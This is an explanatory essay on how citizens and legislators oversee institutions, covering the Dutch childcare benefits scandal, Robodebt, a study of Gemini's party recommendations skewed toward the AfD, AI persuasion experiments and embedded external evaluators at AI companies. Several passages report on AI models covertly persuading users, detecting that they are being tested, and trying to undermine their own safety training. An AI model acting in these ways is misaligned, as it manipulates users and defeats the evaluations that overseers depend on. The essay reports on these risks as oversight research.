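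Rational ignorance does little damage if people can vote sensibly without knowing the details. Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) studied Californians voting on five competing insurance reform measures in 1988. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the contents. The industry's position was an *information shortcut*, a simple cue that replaces detailed knowledge.

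*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, explains that a shortcut works only under certain conditions. The listener has to believe that the speaker knows the subject and shares her interests, and the advice helps her only if she is right. Other people can make the speaker more reliable by checking what he says or punishing him for lying. Californians could easily guess what insurers wanted from an insurance law, but a person who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure may not know what its developer wants or whether that affects the answer.

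Legislators depend on shortcuts too, since few of them are experts in what they oversee. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) rejected the assumption that this leaves them unable to learn what experts are doing, because legislators can take advice from many sources. Complaints are among the sources that take the least of their time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to challenge the agency, and step in when somebody complains.

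Fire-alarm oversight requires almost nothing of the general public, but the people harmed have to notice the harm and complain, the complaint has to reach someone with power, and that person has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) read McCubbins and Schwartz as holding that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. They add that political scientists know far less about why an individual legislator then decides to intervene. Each legislator may reasonably hope that a colleague will intervene instead.

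### When the people harmed do not complain

"Invariably" is hard to square with American health insurance, where patients formally appeal about three denials in a thousand. A low rate is not a problem in itself, because one phone call is enough to bring a fire engine. The trouble starts when some groups complain much less often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two government programmes each decide 100,000 cases and each has a fault:

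| | Welfare benefit | Tax refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who complain | 0.5% | 5% |
| Complaints | 50 | 100 |
| Errors in a random check of 500 cases | about 50 | about 10 |

A legislator who has time for one investigation and relies on complaints would choose the tax refund case, although the benefit fault harms five times as many people. She can't correct for this because she can't tell from the complaints how many people stayed silent. The random check in the last row ranks the two correctly because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

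AI tools that draft complaints would not fix this unless they helped the quieter group more. If they doubled both rates, the legislator would receive 100 complaints about the benefit and 200 about the refund, and make the same choice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare allowance as fraudsters. It could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) condemned this as discrimination.

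The model caused only part of the harm. Fraud teams found many of their targets by investigating whole childcare agencies, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. People with low incomes and people from migrant families were overrepresented among them.

Parents in Eindhoven and their lawyer were the first outsiders to detect the fault. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowance of about 300 families who used the same childcare agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and saw that the authority was treating the families as a group. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 and recommended compensation. That year one of the authority's legal advisers wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents,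 but her superiors set the memo aside.

Individual appeals mostly failed. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. González Pérez, two journalists and two members of parliament moved the government to act by repeatedly demanding documents. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. General compensation came more than six years after the Eindhoven families lost their allowance. Even then, parents had to register, and officials were still assessing them one by one in 2025.

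### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple averaging rather than machine learning. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had told the benefits agency. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her average income was A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, the agency told her to repay.

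The government claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. All of them had received welfare benefits, and many therefore had little money for a lawyer.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. Benefit recipients raised the alarm around the end of 2016, many of them on social media. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not learn that the argument had worked.

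Individual appeals could therefore succeed without protecting anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled the debt, leaving the court little to decide. Her lawyers, from the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, brought another case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A private firm had meanwhile started a class action. Refunds began in July 2020, about three and a half years after the first public complaints. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

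People complained in both countries, so silence cannot be the whole explanation. The Dutch parents' complaints went to a court that shared the authority's reading of the law, and Australian complainants won in a tribunal whose decisions nobody else could see. Complaints worked as an alarm only when somebody could compare many cases and had a reason to keep going. Knowledge of AI would have made little difference, because Robodebt's victims could already see that they had not earned the income attributed to them.

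These two scandals came to light, but harms that no lawyer or journalist pieced together are missing from the record, so the two cases probably make fire alarms look more reliable than they are.

### Chatbots as a shortcut for voters

Chatbots could make voting less demanding, because a person could tell one what she wants and ask which party fits instead of learning each party's programme. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested this in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to that person, from 1 to 5. Gemini then named a party for each voter without talking to any of them.

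Atkinson and Saproza measured how well each party matched each voter with

−∑ *w* |*x* − *z*|

where *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* the party's position according to political scientists, and *w* the importance of the issue to the voter. A perfect match scores 0. If a voter puts herself at 8 on immigration, the party stands at 10 and she gives the issue the maximum importance, that issue alone takes off 10 points.

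Just over half of the voters would have got a better match from Gemini's recommendation than from the party they chose. For just over a third the two were the same, and about 12 percent would have got a worse match. The predicted gain was 32 percent larger for people with the least formal education than for those with the most, and 43 percent larger for the least politically interested than for the most interested.

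This supports the idea that AI can narrow a gap, with some reservations. The score covers only three issues, so a voter who chose her party because of pensions, or because she trusted its leader, counts as badly matched. If less educated people vote for such reasons more often, part of their gain comes from what the survey left out. Gemini also received neat numbers and no information about anyone's schooling, whereas in experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues some models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated. Finally, people uninterested in politics would have to ask an AI for advice. Atkinson and Saproza think they are more likely to do that than to use a traditional voting advice website, because those sites mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics.

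The recommendations were also skewed toward the AfD, a far-right party. Gemini recommended it to 29 percent of the voters, while a simple formula that picked the party with the best score chose it for 19 percent. Just under 15 percent had voted for it. Die Linke, on the far left, got about 2 percent of Gemini's recommendations and 5 percent of the formula's. The cause is unknown, but the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or Gemini may place the other parties differently from the experts. If one voter in ten followed Gemini's recommendation instead of the formula's, the AfD's share would be about one percentage point higher.

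No individual user, however well educated, could have found this bias. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. A conservative voter would have seen a party on her own side of politics and had no obvious reason to object. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared thousands of recommendations with a published standard. Traditional voting advice sites usually explain their method, so critics can at least challenge it.

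Chatbots can also be used to persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler method on 3,160 people, using a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

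The weak effect of hidden persuasion is reassuring, although a one-point shift could still decide a close election. The chatbot that argued openly changed far more minds, which is a problem for the theory of shortcuts because people are supposed to be safer when they can tell what a speaker wants. It may have done so with good arguments. We can't tell from these averages whether people with less education changed their views more, or whether anyone ended up better informed.

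### A few inspectors in place of an informed public

The public knows least about what happens inside AI companies. Outside testers used to see a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists reasons this is not enough: a dangerous model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may detect that it is being tested. In autumn 2026, two companies began letting evaluators work inside their organisations.

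Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The company cannot veto what the evaluators publish, but it can remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

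METR had already started its first large assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already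 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full version. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

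OpenAI's scheme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests.

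In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the scheme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a safety test might well decide not to write. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

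A few inspectors can stand in for the public only if they meet the conditions that Lupia and McCubbins set for any adviser. The evaluators clearly know the subject, but whether they share the public's interests is more contentious. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for its analysis. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

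Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and their regulator can punish it. METR can only publish its findings, so somebody else has to act on them, and Byrne's committee was trying to do so without the evidence.

People also have to believe the inspectors. University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes research by Gulotty and Luo on how caution can backfire. Suppose citizens think there is a 20 percent chance that an oversight body is malicious and will criticise whatever happens. If an honest body would criticise half the time, a citizen who hears criticism should put the chance of malice at 33 percent. If an honest body is so careful that it criticises only one time in ten, the figure rises to 71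 percent. People may therefore see an evaluator's rare warnings as malicious if it waits for overwhelming proof, particularly if a company has removed that proof.

Even excellent inspectors would cover only part of what needs overseeing. They study whether the most advanced models are dangerous, so six people at Anthropic will not discover that a welfare office has matched a rickshaw puller with somebody else's car. They also cannot decide how much risk other people should have to accept.

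### What voters can decide without technical knowledge

Citizens seem able to form views on that last question. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A poll for Knight Foundation (2026) found that 63 percent thought politicians paid too little attention to technology and AI, and nine in ten wanted action on data privacy, with concern in both parties. People can hold these opinions without knowing how a neural network learns, just as they can object to a motorway without knowing how to build one.

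They also had a chance to act on them in the midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Voters can see or worry about all three at home. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the news site Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

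The usual reply, that broad preferences do not settle technical rules, is largely right. The view that AI is advancing "too fast" could justify licences for large models, a temporary ban on training them, or only a duty to report. White's letter mentions a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive for a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, which would require someone to define the speed. METR's main benchmark estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law set the limit at 1.5 times, whoever chose the method would decide whether Anthropic was breaking it.

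Unequal understanding matters most after an election, when officials turn a popular aim into definitions and thresholds. Few people can take part in those choices, and many of them work for AI companies. Voters also leave technical decisions about medicines and bridges to experts, and mostly judge by results. They can do that because a bridge collapse is easy to see, but a benefits system that wrongly refuses people who rarely complain may produce no visible result.

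### What each remedy asks of the individual

The proposals for reducing these inequalities differ a great deal in how much they demand of the person who has been harmed:

| Remedy | What the person has to do | What it needs from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI literacy teaching | Learn, notice the error and make the challenge herself | Teachers and up-to-date material |
| Funded intermediaries | Suspect that something is wrong and find help | Steady money and staff who can compare cases |
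| Collective actions | Often nothing, once someone agrees to be the lead claimant | Lawyers, evidence and a valid legal claim |
| Audits | Nothing | Access to records and somebody who must act on the findings |
| Automatic review | Nothing, or confirm a few details | An institution that knows its fault and can trace everyone affected |

Teaching people about AI requires the most effort from them, and those who already have more education are likely to get more out of it. AI literacy would not have given Robodebt's victims the payslips they needed. Teaching makes more sense for chatbots, where the user decides alone whether to believe an answer. The workshop on questioning AI changed how students behaved, which suggests that practice in checking answers is more useful than facts about how models work.

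Intermediaries ask less of people and can see many cases at once, which an individual cannot. González Pérez and Victoria Legal Aid both used this wider view. Intermediaries' weakness is funding, especially when it comes from the government they are suing.

Collective actions can reach people who never knew they had a claim. The Robodebt case covered everyone affected unless they opted out. But lawyers choose cases they can win, and the payments may be small. The 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, or about A$300 each if divided equally among the 381,000 people who had paid the agency.

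Auditors can find errors that no one has complained about, and a small sample can be enough. If 1 percent of files contain an error, an auditor who checks 300 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if a minority makes up 2 percent of claimants, only about six of those 300 files will be theirs, so the auditor has to sample small groups separately. She also has to check sources outside the file, because only the vehicle register or a visit to the family would have exposed the mistake in Bee's.

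Automatic review most helps people who would never have come forward. Australia refunded Robodebt payments without making people apply, while Dutch parents had to register and then wait for an official to study their case. This is partly because the Australian cases were easier to resolve, since a debt based only on averaging was unlawful for everyone, while the Dutch authority had wronged families in many different ways. Reopening every case also risks reversing correct decisions, so it works best once somebody has identified a specific fault. In Australia, identifying the fault took a legal aid office with two clients willing to sue.
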